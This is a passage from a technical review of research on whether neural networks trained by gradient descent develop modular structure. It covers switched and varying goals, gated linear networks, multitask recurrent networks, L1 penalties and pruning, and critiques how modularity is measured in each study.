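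No one appears to have directly replicated the 2005 neural-network experiment with its original selection scheme, although Kashtan had kept the code and was willing to share it. The evidence for the neural-network half of the original finding therefore comes from the 2005 paper, with partial support from Clune and colleagues.

### Goals that never repeat

To prevent networks from tuning to one repeated switch, the team proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set of goals built from the same subtasks. Each goal would appear only once, or so rarely that tuning to it wouldn't help. A non-modular network that happens to handle one particular switch well would then have no lasting advantage. The team called this randomly sampled modularly varying goals, and recognised that the optimiser might fail to learn anything when the goal keeps changing.

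The suggested test for gradient descent uses pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. A network receives images of two digits, x and y, and must output ax + by. The coefficients a and b change from time to time and are not given as inputs, so the network can learn them only through the loss. Recognising each digit is useful under every goal because only the final arithmetic changes.

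A reader of the proposal ran a small version of the experiment. Each image showed the two digits, x and y, side by side, and the network's second-to-last layer had two units. Under the fixed goal, the network learned x + y for 100 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Under varying goals, it learned ax + by, where a and b were random non-zero integers between −8 and 8 that changed every 10 epochs. For the last 10 epochs, a and b were both 1, so that the two networks finished on the same task.

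To measure modularity, the experimenter kept one digit in place, swapped the other for a random one and recorded how far the network's activity moved. If v and w are the lists of activities before and after the swap, the score is

|v − w| / √(|v| |w|),

which is the size of the change relative to the size of the activity. In a network with a separate part for each digit, about half of the units should stay as they were, so the score should be low. It averaged about 0.68, give or take 0.02, for the fixed goal and 0.55, give or take 0.05, for the varying goals, with about four runs of each. That is a fall of roughly a fifth.

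The difference looks too large to be chance, but it is weak evidence of modules because a network that ignores its input scores zero, the best possible result. The varying-goal networks had only 10 epochs on the final task, against 100 for the others, and once or twice they failed to predict anything, so they may have responded less to the digits overall. Comparing the networks at equal accuracy would address this. The experiment also had no networks that switched between unrelated goals. Kashtan and Alon used that control to attribute modularity to shared subgoals rather than to switching itself.

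A deeper problem is that the score depends only on lengths and distances, which stay the same when a layer's activity is rotated. In the small rotated network that distinguishes the measures of modularity, flipping one input gives a score of 2/√2, or about 1.41, before and after the rotation. Real networks are not linear, so the score can respond to their structure to some extent, but a lower value doesn't show that the units have split into groups. The experimenter was also dissatisfied with the measure and named the lack of a good one as the main obstacle.

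### An image classifier with changing labels

Lu Chen and Masayuki Murata ran the largest tests of switched goals on ordinary gradient-trained networks. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 training images. The network was convolutional, meaning that its early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each goal was a yes-or-no question about one category, such as whether the image shows an airplane. They switched goals by changing the labels while keeping the same images.

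These goals have no explicit subgoals in common, but Chen and Murata reasoned that natural images share simple features such as edges and curves, so a network could reuse its early layers from one goal to the next. In terms of the AI Safety Camp definition, two perfect solutions could then differ only near the output.

In the journal study, the program switched between airplanes and trucks after every epoch for about 600 epochs. To score modularity, Chen and Murata turned the convolutional layers into a graph. Each node was a channel, which is the output of one set of filters, and the strength of each edge depended on how much the weights varied within the filter between two channels. They then searched for the division of the graph with the highest Q.

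| Network | Q |
|---|---|
| Random initial weights (average of ten) | 0.142 |
| Airplanes only | 0.187 |
| Trucks for 100 epochs, then airplanes | 0.193 |
| Airplanes only, with shrinking weights | 0.200 |
| Airplanes and trucks in alternation, with shrinking weights | 0.204 |
| One fixed goal, smaller learning rate | 0.234 |

*Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* concludes that switching raises modularity, but the table barely supports this. The switched-goal procedure also multiplied every filter weight by 0.99 at regular intervals, which is a form of connection cost. Shrinking the weights without switching produced about three quarters of the increase over the plain fixed goal. Switching accounts for the remaining 0.005, which is less than the difference between the two fixed-goal networks without shrinkage. Each trained network in the table is a single run,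 so a gap of that size could easily be noise.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, had a much larger effect than switching. The fixed-goal network in the second row used a rate of 0.07. In a later experiment in the same study, a rate of 0.01 gave a Q of 0.234, higher than that of the switched-goal network. Switching goals raised Q in two other comparisons, from 0.186 to 0.220 when the fixed goal was birds and from 0.198 to 0.219 on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs. Those gaps are wider, but they too reflect shrinkage as well as switching. Q also tended to rise as the number of goals grew from two to eight.

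Without a comparison to shuffled versions of the trained networks, the table cannot show how much of each score comes from the spread of weight sizes alone. The graph also leaves out the fully connected layers near the output, where most changes would occur after a goal switch if the network reused its early features.

The effects on learning new categories were clearer. After training, Chen and Murata gave the networks a new category to learn. The network that had alternated between airplanes and trucks learned to recognise both cats and ships faster than either the airplane-only network or the one with shrinking weights and no switching. The advantage was larger for cats, which have less in common with airplanes than ships do. With some other pairs of training goals, the switched network learned ships more slowly than the network with a fixed goal.

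This may have nothing to do with modules. A network that has learned two categories has a wider range of features than a network that has learned one. In another experiment, Chen and Murata kept the goal fixed and shrank only the weights between the groups that the search for Q had found. Q rose to 0.55, yet the network learned new categories more slowly than the switched-goal network, whose Q was 0.20. The two experiments used different learning rates, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that something other than Q explains most of the benefit of switching.

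A companion paper from the same year, Chen and Murata's *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*, examined catastrophic forgetting, which happens when training on a new goal overwrites the weights that served an old one. Chen and Murata measured how quickly a trained network could learn to recognise airplanes. They did not use the obvious test, which is to train on one goal, then on another, and check what remains of the first. Networks that had alternated between airplanes and ships reached 96.5 per cent accuracy on the training images within a few epochs, while answering no every time would score 90 per cent. A network trained only on ships was slower, but it had never learned airplanes. The comparison therefore shows that the switched networks kept something useful, but it doesn't show that a modular structure protected it.

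The companion paper also varied the number of goals from two to ten and the interval between switches from one epoch to 100. Longer intervals allowed higher accuracy on each goal but weakened the advantage in relearning airplanes. At an interval of 100 epochs, networks with more than six goals relearned airplanes more slowly than networks with fewer goals, and the advantage disappeared. The training schedule probably explains this. Training stopped at the end of the first full round of goals to pass 600 epochs, so a network with seven or more goals went through them only once. It trained on airplanes for the first 100 epochs and then on other goals for at least 600.

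To examine the networks' structure, Chen and Murata counted small wiring patterns of four nodes, such as two nodes that both connect to the same two others. After they removed the weakest connections, the densest patterns were more common in networks trained on switched goals than in networks with random weights. Training on a fixed goal had the same effect, but a weaker one. They interpreted this as a sign of modularity, but the patterns only show that connections cluster locally, and a network can have many of them without dividing into groups. Chen's final report on the project, *2021 Fiscal Year Final Research Report*, adds that Chen applied switched goals to deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards.

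### Fast gates and slow weights

In an ordinary network, every weight is free to change after a switch, so gradient descent can just overwrite the old solution. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied a network that has another option. It contains several parallel paths, each with a table of weights Wₚ and a single number cₚ, the gate, that scales the output of the whole path:

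y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x + …

Gradient descent trains both the weights and the gates, and the gates learn faster. One penalty discourages negative gates, and another pulls their total size towards 1. Gates of 1 and 0 satisfy both penalties just as well as two gates of ½, so the penalties alone do not favour giving each path its own task.

The tasks were random linear functions, chosen so that different tasks require unrelated outputs for the same input. The network trained on them in blocks, without being told which task it was on or when the task changed. With two tasks and two paths, the network at first relearned both paths in each block to suit the current task. After several blocks, each path specialized in one task. From then on, the network handled a switch mostly by adjusting its gates, and it adapted faster and faster. A control network without the penalties or the difference in speed kept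 relearning each task from scratch.

The mathematics shows why the division of labour builds on itself. Sandbrink and colleagues reduce each path to a pair of numbers, wₚ, which says how much of task 1 and how much of task 2 the path contains. The target is (1, 0) during task 1 and (0, 1) during task 2, and the error ε is the target minus the current output. Gradient descent then gives

τ_w · dwₚ/dt = cₚ ε

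τ_c · dcₚ/dt = wₚ · ε − (the slope of the penalties),

where τ_w and τ_c set how slowly the weights and the gates change. By the first equation, a path learns in proportion to its gate, so a closed gate protects what its path has learned. By the second, a gate opens when the content of its path would reduce the error and closes when it would increase it.

Suppose path 1 holds task 1 and path 2 holds task 2, so that w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and only the first gate is open. When task 2 begins, the error ε is (−1, 1). The product wₚ · ε is −1 for path 1 and +1 for path 2, so the first gate closes while the second opens. Now suppose both paths hold task 1 and both gates are at ½. The product is −1 for both paths, so the gates move together, and the only way to remove the error is to rewrite both paths.

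Sandbrink and colleagues summarise the state of the network by two differences. One, c̄ = c₁ − c₂, says how far apart the gates are. The other, w̄, says how far the paths have specialised, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when each holds exactly one task. If both paths are equally specialised,

τ_c · dc̄/dt = w̄ (ε₁ − ε₂)

τ_w · dw̄/dt = ½ c̄ (ε₁ − ε₂).

As the paths specialise, the gates separate further, which directs learning to the right path and makes the paths more specialised. This feedback starts from small differences in the random initial weights.

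A switch does some damage, because the old gate is still open when the new task begins, and its path starts to learn the wrong thing. For a fully specialised network, the two equations give

w̄ = √(1 − (τ_c / 2τ_w)(1 − c̄²)).

Specialisation is lowest when the gates are equal, at c̄ = 0. With the main simulation's values, τ_c = 0.03 and τ_w = 1.3, it falls only to 0.994. If the gates were as slow as the weights, it would fall to 0.71. These figures overstate how well specialisation is protected, because the formula leaves out learning that moves both paths towards the current task. This omission matters more when the gates are fast. In large networks the gates may not need a special learning rate. A gate's gradient sums contributions from every dimension of its path, so gates become faster relative to individual weights as the tasks grow.

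Longer blocks help the paths to specialise, even when total training time stays the same. When blocks are very short, the paths unlearn in each block nearly everything they learned in the previous one. A smaller effect remains because a path with a slight lead on the current task opens its gate a little, and so learns a little more. This gain grows with the square of the block length. Doubling the block length therefore quadruples the gain per block but halves the number of blocks, so the network specialises about twice as fast. The calculation assumes that blocks are short compared with the time the gates take to change, but simulations over a wider range also found more specialisation with longer blocks.

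The networks of Sandbrink and colleagues need to stay on one task long enough for their gates to respond. Their tasks conflict, so a network trained only on the average of the tasks would settle on a compromise that fits neither. Extremely fast switching does work in the linear model of Kashtan and colleagues, but there one matrix satisfies both goals. The goals of the evolved retina networks also conflict, yet slow switching was less effective for them than fast switching. Those networks had no gates to protect their modules during a long period on one goal.

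A major limitation of this result is that the designers imposed the modularity by building in separate paths and gates. Training only decided which path handled which task. Built-in separation is useful when tasks arrive in sequence. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) trained networks on one task, then a second, then the first again, and a network with separate modules kept high accuracy and showed little interference however similar the tasks were. The 2026 results don't show whether training would create the separation.

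Two further experiments by Sandbrink and colleagues come closer to the original question. In one, they made three tasks by adding pairs of simpler functions, A + B, A + C and B + C, so that every task shared a part with every other. The three paths learned A, B and C, although the network had never been trained on any of them alone. The modules thus matched the shared subgoals rather than the tasks, which is the result modularly varying goals are supposed to produce.

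Sandbrink and colleagues also trained a plain linear network with two fully connected layers, without the separate paths of their other model. When the second layer learned faster and had penalties similar to those in the other model, its weights began to act as gates, and the first layer's units divided between the two tasks. Without the penalties, this didn't happen. Switching goals during gradient descent can therefore produce a division of labour without built-in paths, provided that one layer learns faster and is constrained by penalties. The network had twice as many hidden units as outputs, which gave it room to store both solutions. Sandbrink and colleagues identified the groups by matching each hidden unit to the known tasks, and did not compute Q or any other measure of how modular the wiring was.

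Sandbrink and colleagues attached the gated paths to the last hidden layer of a convolutional network already trained to classify MNIST digits. They then alternated between the usual labels and a rearranged set, in which the even digits took the first five labels and the odd digits the last five. After the first few switches, the gated network quickly recovered its accuracy each time the original labels returned, whereas the ordinary network had to relearn them. Unlike the relearning tests on CIFAR-10, this test measures forgetting directly. But the two tasks differ only in which label each digit gets, the features came from earlier training on a fixed goal, and the gated paths were again part of the design.

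## Training on many tasks at once

When goals alternate, each update serves only the current goal and may undo what an earlier one required. In joint training, all the goals contribute to each update. With K tasks, a weight w becomes

w − (η/K) Σ ∂Lₖ/∂w,

where Lₖ is the loss on task k and the sum runs over all the tasks. In practice, the program often draws one task at random for each small batch of examples, which gives the same update on average. The network never has to move from a solution for one goal to a solution for another, so a design that is easy to change has no advantage. If joint training produces modules, the reason must be a different one.

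Jointly trained networks also usually receive an input that indicates which task applies. Without such a signal, the best compromise between the two conflicting retina goals is to output ½ when only one side shows an object. An extra input that is 0 for "and" and 1 for "or" removes the conflict. The network then has a single goal, which is to answer yes when at least two of these are present: an object on the left, an object on the right, and a signal of 1. Joint training with a task signal is therefore training on a fixed goal with more inputs, so it tests the value of shared subtasks but not the value of adapting to change.

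### Twenty cognitive tasks in one network

In 2019 a team of neuroscientists at New York University, Columbia and Stanford trained recurrent networks to each perform 20 tasks taken from experiments on animals. In the Go tasks, the network responds in the direction of a stimulus, and in the Anti tasks, in the opposite direction. Other tasks require it to pick the stronger of two stimuli, sometimes after a delay, or to judge whether two stimuli match. The standard network had 256 units with the softplus activation function. One input signaled when to hold still, 64 inputs described the stimuli, and 20 rule inputs, one per task, identified the current task.

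To find out which units each task used, the team measured each unit's task variance, which is how much its activity varied across the stimuli of a task. A unit with the same activity for every stimulus carries no information about them and scores zero. The team then grouped units with similar scores across the 20 tasks and found about 15 clusters. One was active mainly in the Anti tasks. Another was used for both immediate and delayed comparisons of two stimuli, so the clusters matched processes shared by several tasks rather than matching individual tasks.

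Lesions, which cut all of a cluster's outgoing connections, confirmed that the clusters mattered. The clearest case involved two tasks that presented the same kinds of stimuli. Each stimulus had a strength in two modalities (comparable to colour and motion), and the network had to compare the strengths in one modality and ignore the other. For each unit, the team calculated

FTV = (TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B)),

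where TV(A) and TV(B) are the unit's variances in the two tasks. The value is 1 for a unit that serves only task A, −1 for one that serves only task B, and 0 for one that serves both equally. Most units fell near one of these three values. Removing the units near 1 destroyed performance on the first task and left the others intact, and removing those near −1 did the same for the second task. Removing the shared units harmed all the tasks in which the network had to compare stimuli. The private groups thus show a double dissociation, and they emerged without built-in paths.

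The wiring between these groups is less modular than their functions. Each private group excited itself but also strongly inhibited the other, so a Q computed from absolute weights would understate their separation. *Growing Brains* (2023), a study of wiring costs, notes more generally that recurrent networks trained on such tasks can be functionally modular without being anatomically modular.

The number of clusters depended heavily on the activation function and less on the other settings. The team trained 256 networks that differed in activation function, architecture, initial weights and the strength of penalties on weights and activity. More than 80 per cent of the networks with softplus or the similar function ReLU developed more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh, or a version of tanh that cuts off negative values, had only two, the smallest number the clustering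 method allowed. Every tanh network that learned all 20 tasks used a more elaborate recurrent design with gates, so the comparison does not cover simple tanh networks.

All the networks in this comparison trained on the same tasks, so having many tasks with common parts isn't enough to make single units specialise. It may still be enough to separate the computations, because Saha and colleagues found separate subspaces in tanh networks whose units looked completely mixed.

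### Parts that several tasks reuse

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, examined what the clusters compute. They trained similar networks on 15 tasks and looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that would stay the same if the inputs stayed constant. Fixed points govern how the activity moves. For example, a network can remember a direction using a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. The stimulus pushes the activity towards one place on the ring, where it stays after the stimulus ends. Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable arrangements dynamical motifs.

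To test whether two tasks share a motif, they changed the rule input from one task's value to the other's in 20 steps and located the fixed points at each step. If the relevant fixed points move smoothly, the tasks use the same motif. If they jump or change from stable to unstable, the tasks probably use different motifs, although another route between the two inputs might still connect those motifs. A task that required a response towards a remembered direction shared a ring with one that required the opposite response. Two tasks with little in common, one requiring an immediate response and the other a delayed opposite response, shared no motif during the stimulus.

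Driscoll and colleagues linked the motifs to groups of units by lesioning those groups. One cluster was most active when the network gave a delayed response. Removing it barely changed activity during the stimulus, but afterwards the ring no longer rotated into the directions that affect the output, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. The boundaries between clusters were partly arbitrary, and for two of the six lesions reported in detail, the researchers had to combine neighbouring clusters.

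They also tested whether the network could use its motifs in a new task. They trained networks on only two tasks, a delayed opposite response and a response from memory, then froze everything and trained a single new rule input for a third task, an opposite response from memory. The networks learned this task about as quickly and as well as networks that had already trained on all 14 other tasks. When the first two tasks did not include an opposite response, learning was much slower and more variable. The frozen network therefore contained parts that a new input could combine, much as Kashtan and Alon's networks could recombine their modules when the goal changed.

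Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the modular organisation comes from the tasks' shared subtasks, though they allow that gradient descent itself may contribute. One could separate these explanations by training networks on the same number of tasks but with no shared subtasks, as Kashtan and Alon did when they switched between unrelated goals. The standard networks of Driscoll and colleagues also had mild penalties on squared weights and on activity, which might themselves favour modules.

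They found similar clusters in tanh networks, but these did not line up with single units. They explain this by proposing that motifs that could conflict need directions at right angles to each other. If activity is penalized and cannot be negative, giving each motif its own units achieves this with the smallest penalty. The 2019 results suggest that this explanation is incomplete, since the non-negative version of tanh also produced very few clusters. Unlike softplus, that function levels off for large inputs, which may also matter.

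### When units specialise and when only subspaces do

Cognitive tasks differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of specialisation. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) uses a simpler problem. A network with one hidden layer receives several binary features and a signal for one of two contexts. For each task, it must sort the inputs into two categories by a rule that depends on the context. A threshold on a weighted sum of the features is enough to do this within one context but usually not across both, so the hidden layer has to transform the inputs first.

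Johnston and Fusi distinguish three solutions. In explicit modularity, some hidden units are active only in the first context and others only in the second. In implicit modularity, each context has its own subspace, but the subspaces are spread across the same units. An unstructured solution mixes features and context in many combinations, and neither context has its own units or subspace.

The experiments varied the number of tasks and the form of the input. In a disentangled input, each feature has its own dimension, as does the context signal. In an unstructured input, each dimension stands for one particular combination of values, such as a green square in the first context. Intermediate inputs mixed the two forms.

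| | One task | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangled input | Units specialise | Units specialise |
| Unstructured input | No modules | Only subspaces specialise |

A single task can make units specialise if its rule depends on the context, while ten tasks don't if the input is already thoroughly mixed. When Johnston and Fusi mapped the boundaries between the three solutions, they counted a network as explicitly modular if more than 5 per cent of its units were active in only one context, which is a low bar for specialisation.

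In their explanation of the disentangled case, the network can divide its inputs into two groups and handle each with separate units. Dividing the inputs by context always works, because each task is simple within a context. Dividing them by a feature sometimes works too, but each additional task can rule out some of the features that would otherwise work.

| Correct answer in context 1 / context 2 | Divide by context | Divide by x | Divide by y |
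|---|---|---|---|
| x / y | Works | Works | Works |
| x / opposite of x | Works | Works | Fails |
| y / opposite of y | Works | Fails | Works |

A network that has to perform all three tasks can divide its inputs only by context. Johnston and Fusi calculated that the expected number of other ways to divide the inputs falls quickly as tasks are added. In their simulations, the contexts' subspaces likewise became more separate with more tasks. Adding tasks therefore strengthens the separation by context, although units can specialise without the extra tasks.

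With an unstructured input, a weighted sum can already solve every task, so the network does not need to divide anything. Any structure in the hidden layer then comes from regularities in the required answers, which can be detected only with enough tasks. For intermediate inputs, Johnston and Fusi propose that the network can learn from either the disentangled part of the input or the mixed part, and comes to rely on whichever allows faster learning. They measured these speeds by training separate networks on each part alone, and found that units specialised when the disentangled part gave faster learning.

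The modules in these networks correspond to contexts, which play the role of goals, whereas the modules in the evolved retina networks corresponded to subgoals that both goals shared. Separating contexts can reduce interference between goals, but it does not by itself give the network a reusable part. The benefits also depend on which tasks the network learns next. In *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026), modular networks learned related tasks quickly, while non-modular networks had the advantage on unrelated tasks.

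### Small networks and growing networks

Unlike these studies, *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network* (Wu and Gu, 2024) measured whether the wiring itself had split into groups in networks trained on the 20 cognitive tasks. Wu and Gu computed Q from the absolute values of the recurrent weights, using a version of the formula that treats incoming and outgoing connections separately.

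With 64 or 32 units, Q did not depend on the number of tasks. With 25 or 16 units, it rose as tasks were added, and at 16 units the networks trained on only three tasks had clearly lower scores than the rest. Wu and Gu conclude that limited capacity forces networks to become modular. But the smaller networks also performed the tasks less well, which may have made their weights more uneven, and uneven weights can raise Q by chance. Comparing each network with a shuffled version of itself would show how much of the increase reflects modularity rather than uneven weights. The averages also come from only five runs.

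Driscoll and colleagues had expected limited capacity to explain why tasks share motifs, but the tasks still shared motifs when they trained networks nearly ten times as large, without noise. The two results are compatible, because tasks can reuse a computation even if the units that perform it are not densely connected. Limited capacity may still affect how the units are connected, even if tasks share motifs without it.

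In a second experiment, Wu and Gu compared two sets of networks with 84 units each. Each network in the first set had 800 connections from the start, about 11 per cent of those possible. Each network in the second set started with none and gained 10 every 500 batches until it had 800. The growing networks ended with higher Q whether the program placed connections at random, favoured short distances or combined the two rules. The number of connections cannot explain this result, since it was the same in both sets by the end. One possible explanation is that connections in the growing networks trained for different lengths of time. The first trained for about 40,000 batches and the last for only a few hundred, which could leave a few strong connections among many weak ones.

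The fuller study that followed, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, compared networks trained on one task, on several tasks at once, and on several tasks introduced one after another. Networks trained on several tasks were more modular than those trained on one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Networks that were given the tasks one after another were the most modular, and they also kept their performance better when the experimenters removed selected connections.

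In 2019, the neuroscientists found that units became more mixed when they trained tasks in sequence and protected the weights that mattered for earlier ones. This seems to conflict with the advantage of introducing tasks gradually, but the order of the tasks did not cause the mixing. The two tasks whose units they compared were trained together in one block, and freezing some of the weights had a similar effect, so the mixing came from limiting which weights could change. The comparison also concerned what units do, while Q describes how they connect.

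In the later study, *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) also tested whether the modular wiring was useful in itself. They kept a trained network's connection mask, which records which connections exist, and gave the connections new initial weights. The network then learned better than it would have without the mask, particularly when capacity was limited. The benefit must come from the pattern of connections, because the learned weights were gone. However, features of the pattern other than modularity could also help, so attributing the benefit to modularity requires a comparison with less modular masks that have the same number of connections.

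### What the task signal does

In the 2019 networks, the rule input for one of the two modality tasks strongly inhibited the units that served the other task. This inhibition turned off a whole group of units at once, much like the gates of Sandbrink and colleagues, but it needed no learning after a task switch.

Rule inputs could also be combined. With the Anti and delayed Go rules active and the Go rule subtracted, the network performed the delayed Anti task even though that task's own rule input was off. This still worked when each rule was a pattern across 20 inputs instead of a single active input, so the signal doesn't need a separate input for each task. Combining rules failed, however, for tasks that required matching two stimuli. Johnston and Fusi's unstructured inputs differ because they mix the signal with the stimulus, but they also mix all the other features, so the experiment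 doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the signal alone.

Task-selective sets of weights can form without a task signal. Shi and colleagues found them in networks that had a separate block of outputs for each task, though training also penalised the absolute size of the weights. Removing the signal from the cognitive tasks would not be a fair test. Go and Anti require opposite responses to the same stimulus through the same outputs, so the network could no longer do both.

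For the retina task, a signal indicating the current goal would probably not be enough to produce the modules that evolved in 2005. A single final unit can combine the signal with the left and right results, so the network does not need separate units for "and" and "or". Without changes of goal, training also adds no new pressure to keep the left and right detectors separate.

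## L1 penalties and pruning

Clune and colleagues' connection cost worked even when it only counted connections, but a count has no useful gradient. Researchers who train with gradient descent therefore either penalise the size of the weights or delete weights during training.

### Why an L1 penalty produces zeros

An L2 penalty adds λΣw² to the task loss L, and an L1 penalty adds λΣ|w|. The sums run over all the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single weight, the slope of the penalty is 2λw under L2 and λ · sign(w) under L1, where sign(w) is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. The gradient steps become

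L2: w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + 2λw)

L1: w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λ · sign(w)).

Suppose a weight starts at 1 and has no effect on the task, so that ∂L/∂w is zero. With ηλ = 0.005, each L2 step removes 1 per cent of the weight's current value. The weight falls to 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200, and it never reaches zero. Each L1 step removes 0.005 regardless of the weight's size, so the weight reaches zero after 200 steps.

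The difference matters most for weights that help the task only a little. Let the task loss be ½(w − a)², so that the task alone would set the weight to a. Under L2, the total loss is lowest at w = a/(1 + 2λ), which is zero only if a is zero. Under L1, the best weight is exactly zero whenever a lies between −λ and λ, and otherwise it is a moved towards zero by λ. With λ = 0.1, a weight that the task would set to 0.05 settles at 0.042 under L2 and at 0 under L1. The L2 penalty is flat at zero, so the slightest pull from the task moves the weight away. The L1 penalty has a kink there, and the task must pull harder than λ to move the weight at all. (With steps of a fixed size, the weight actually hops back and forth across zero, so programs usually treat very small weights as zero.)

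### Rotated layers

The penalties also differ in how they treat mixed computations. For example, in the small network where a 45-degree rotation mixed two computations, the first-layer weights before the rotation form the identity matrix, with two ones and two zeros. After the rotation, all four weights are 0.71 or −0.71.

| | Identity matrix | 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 2 | 4 |
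| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2 | 2.83 |

For a rotation by any angle θ, the squared weights add up to 2(cos²θ + sin²θ), which is always 2, so mixing the inputs doesn't change an L2 penalty. The absolute weights add up to 2(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which is lowest when each unit carries one input, and any small rotation from there increases it. The effect grows with the size of the layer: in a layer of 256 units, a rotation that spreads every signal evenly over all the units leaves the sum of squares unchanged but multiplies the sum of absolute weights by 16.

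L1 does not penalise every kind of mixing. In the linear model of Kashtan and colleagues, the absolute weights add up to 1 for both the mixed row (½, ½) and the modular row (1, 0), so L1 penalises both rows equally. The squared weights add up to ½ for the mixed row and 1 for the modular row, so L2 penalises the mixed row less. The square roots of the absolute weights, Σ|w|^0.5, add up to 1.41 for the mixed row and 1 for the modular row, so a penalty on this sum would penalise the modular row less, even without any change of goal.

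### Sparse networks without modules

An L1 penalty depends on the sizes of the weights, not on which units they connect. Shuffling the weights within a layer does not change it, so it cannot favour a network whose connections fall into groups over an equally sparse one whose connections do not. Any grouping has to come from the task, for example because some outputs need only some of the inputs.

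Reducing the number of connections can make a network less modular. Connecting ten inputs directly to ten outputs takes 100 connections, but routing everything through one shared unit takes 20. If the task can tolerate that bottleneck, the design with fewer connections is a hub on which everything depends. Similarly, linking nine units to a tenth joins all ten with nine connections, the fewest possible, and no division of that network into modules gives a Q above 0.

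### Pruned image classifiers

Pruning deletes weights directly. Filan and colleagues used a common form of it in their studies of clusterability:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way for 20 epochs.
2. Rank the weights in each layer by absolute value and set the smallest half to zero.
3. Continue training, so that the remaining weights can make up for the loss, and remove a few more of the smallest weights every ten steps.
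4. Stop removing weights when 90 per cent of them are zero, 20 epochs after pruning began.

Pruning removes weights more slowly as it goes on. After a fraction t of the pruning period, the share of weights set to zero is 0.9 − 0.4(1 − t)³, which reaches 85 per cent at the halfway point. The procedure selects weights for removal only by size, although a small weight from a very active unit can matter more than a large weight from a less active one.

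The main networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST or pictures of clothing from a similar collection, Fashion-MNIST. Filan and colleagues trained five networks in each condition. These are the average n-cuts with 12 groups for handwritten digits (lower means more modular):

| Training method | n-cut before pruning | Shuffled versions | n-cut after pruning | Shuffled versions |
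|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.02 | 10.17 | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 10.06 | 2.72 |
| L2 | 9.64 | 9.39 | 8.34 | 8.60 |

Without a penalty, pruning lowered the n-cut by 1.14, but it also lowered the n-cut of the shuffled versions by 0.99. Most of the change therefore comes from having fewer connections, wherever they are. A small real effect remains, because each of the five networks scored lower than all its shuffles. Dropout made the gap between the networks and their shuffles much wider, although it may do so by turning units into near-copies of each other, as Lange and colleagues suggested.

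Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. For the networks trained with dropout and pruning, that share is still about 70 per cent. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the first version of this work, described its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Networks trained with an L1 penalty were far less clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves, the reverse of what the connection-cost experiments would suggest, and pruning widened the gap. This is likely because the penalty left a few heavily used units and many with almost no connections. Shuffling scatters the surviving weights over all the units, where they form small isolated groups with a very low n-cut. The trained network can't split up this way because its signals have to get from the input to the output.

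On a task with many shared parts, however, L1 had the opposite effect. Filan and colleagues trained networks to compute 512 outputs from two numbers, x and y. Each output was the sum of a different selection of terms such as x² and xy², so a network could compute each term once and reuse it in many outputs. After pruning, networks trained without a penalty had an n-cut of 8.01, against 9.30 for the shuffles, while those trained with L1 had an n-cut of 6.67, against 8.47. L1 thus lowered the n-cut and widened the gap from the shuffles, but the networks' error on new examples was eight times as large. L1 may help when the task has useful divisions, but these two tasks differ in too many ways to establish this.

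Other experiments make it doubtful that the clusters in the image classifiers reflect parts of the problem. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With 3,000 images, the networks without dropout memorised all the labels and scored 8.75 after pruning, against 9.15 for their shuffles. That gap is slightly larger than the one for handwritten digits, yet random labels have no subproblems, so learning apparently organises the weights somewhat even when the task has no structure. In a related test, networks that learned both to recognise digits and to count lines were no more clusterable than networks that learned only to count lines.

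The findings also varied with the type of network. None of the small convolutional networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffles after pruning. A larger convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, was more clusterable than its shuffles after pruning only if it was trained with dropout. Six well-known image classifiers trained by other researchers each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but sometimes only slightly. ResNet-34 had an n-cut of 6.32, against 6.38 for its shuffles.

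In a 2022 footnote, the AI Safety Camp team relayed a second-hand account, attributed to Filan, that the experimenters had repeated the clusterability experiments with a different measure of modularity and found nothing beyond chance. The team did not name the measure or give any figures. The account is plausible, because the team had itself found that a measure computed from weights and one computed from derivatives could disagree about whether a network was modular. The clusterability results are therefore best read as results about the n-cut, not as general evidence that pruning produces modules.

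Another experiment by Filan and colleagues bears on whether gradient descent destroys modularity, as evolution did under a fixed goal. Before training, they assigned the hidden units to ten random groups, then strengthened the initial weights within groups and weakened those between them. After ordinary training and pruning on digits, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffles, and accuracy did not fall. In these networks, gradient descent left much of the imposed structure in place over 40 epochs. The same treatment had much less effect on convolutional networks.

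Pruning may also make a network's connections run more in one direction. In *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Weight-Tied Recurrent Computation*, Song (2025) started with a small layer in which every neuron connects to every other. Song measured order as the largest share of connection strength that can run forwards when the neurons are arranged in a line, so a network with no feedback scores 1. On a simple logic task, training alone raised the score by only 0.03. Training while keeping only the largest half of the weights raised it by 0.12, compared with 0.04 for the same pruning in untrained networks. The scores varied widely between runs, and even a strict order does not divide a network into modules.

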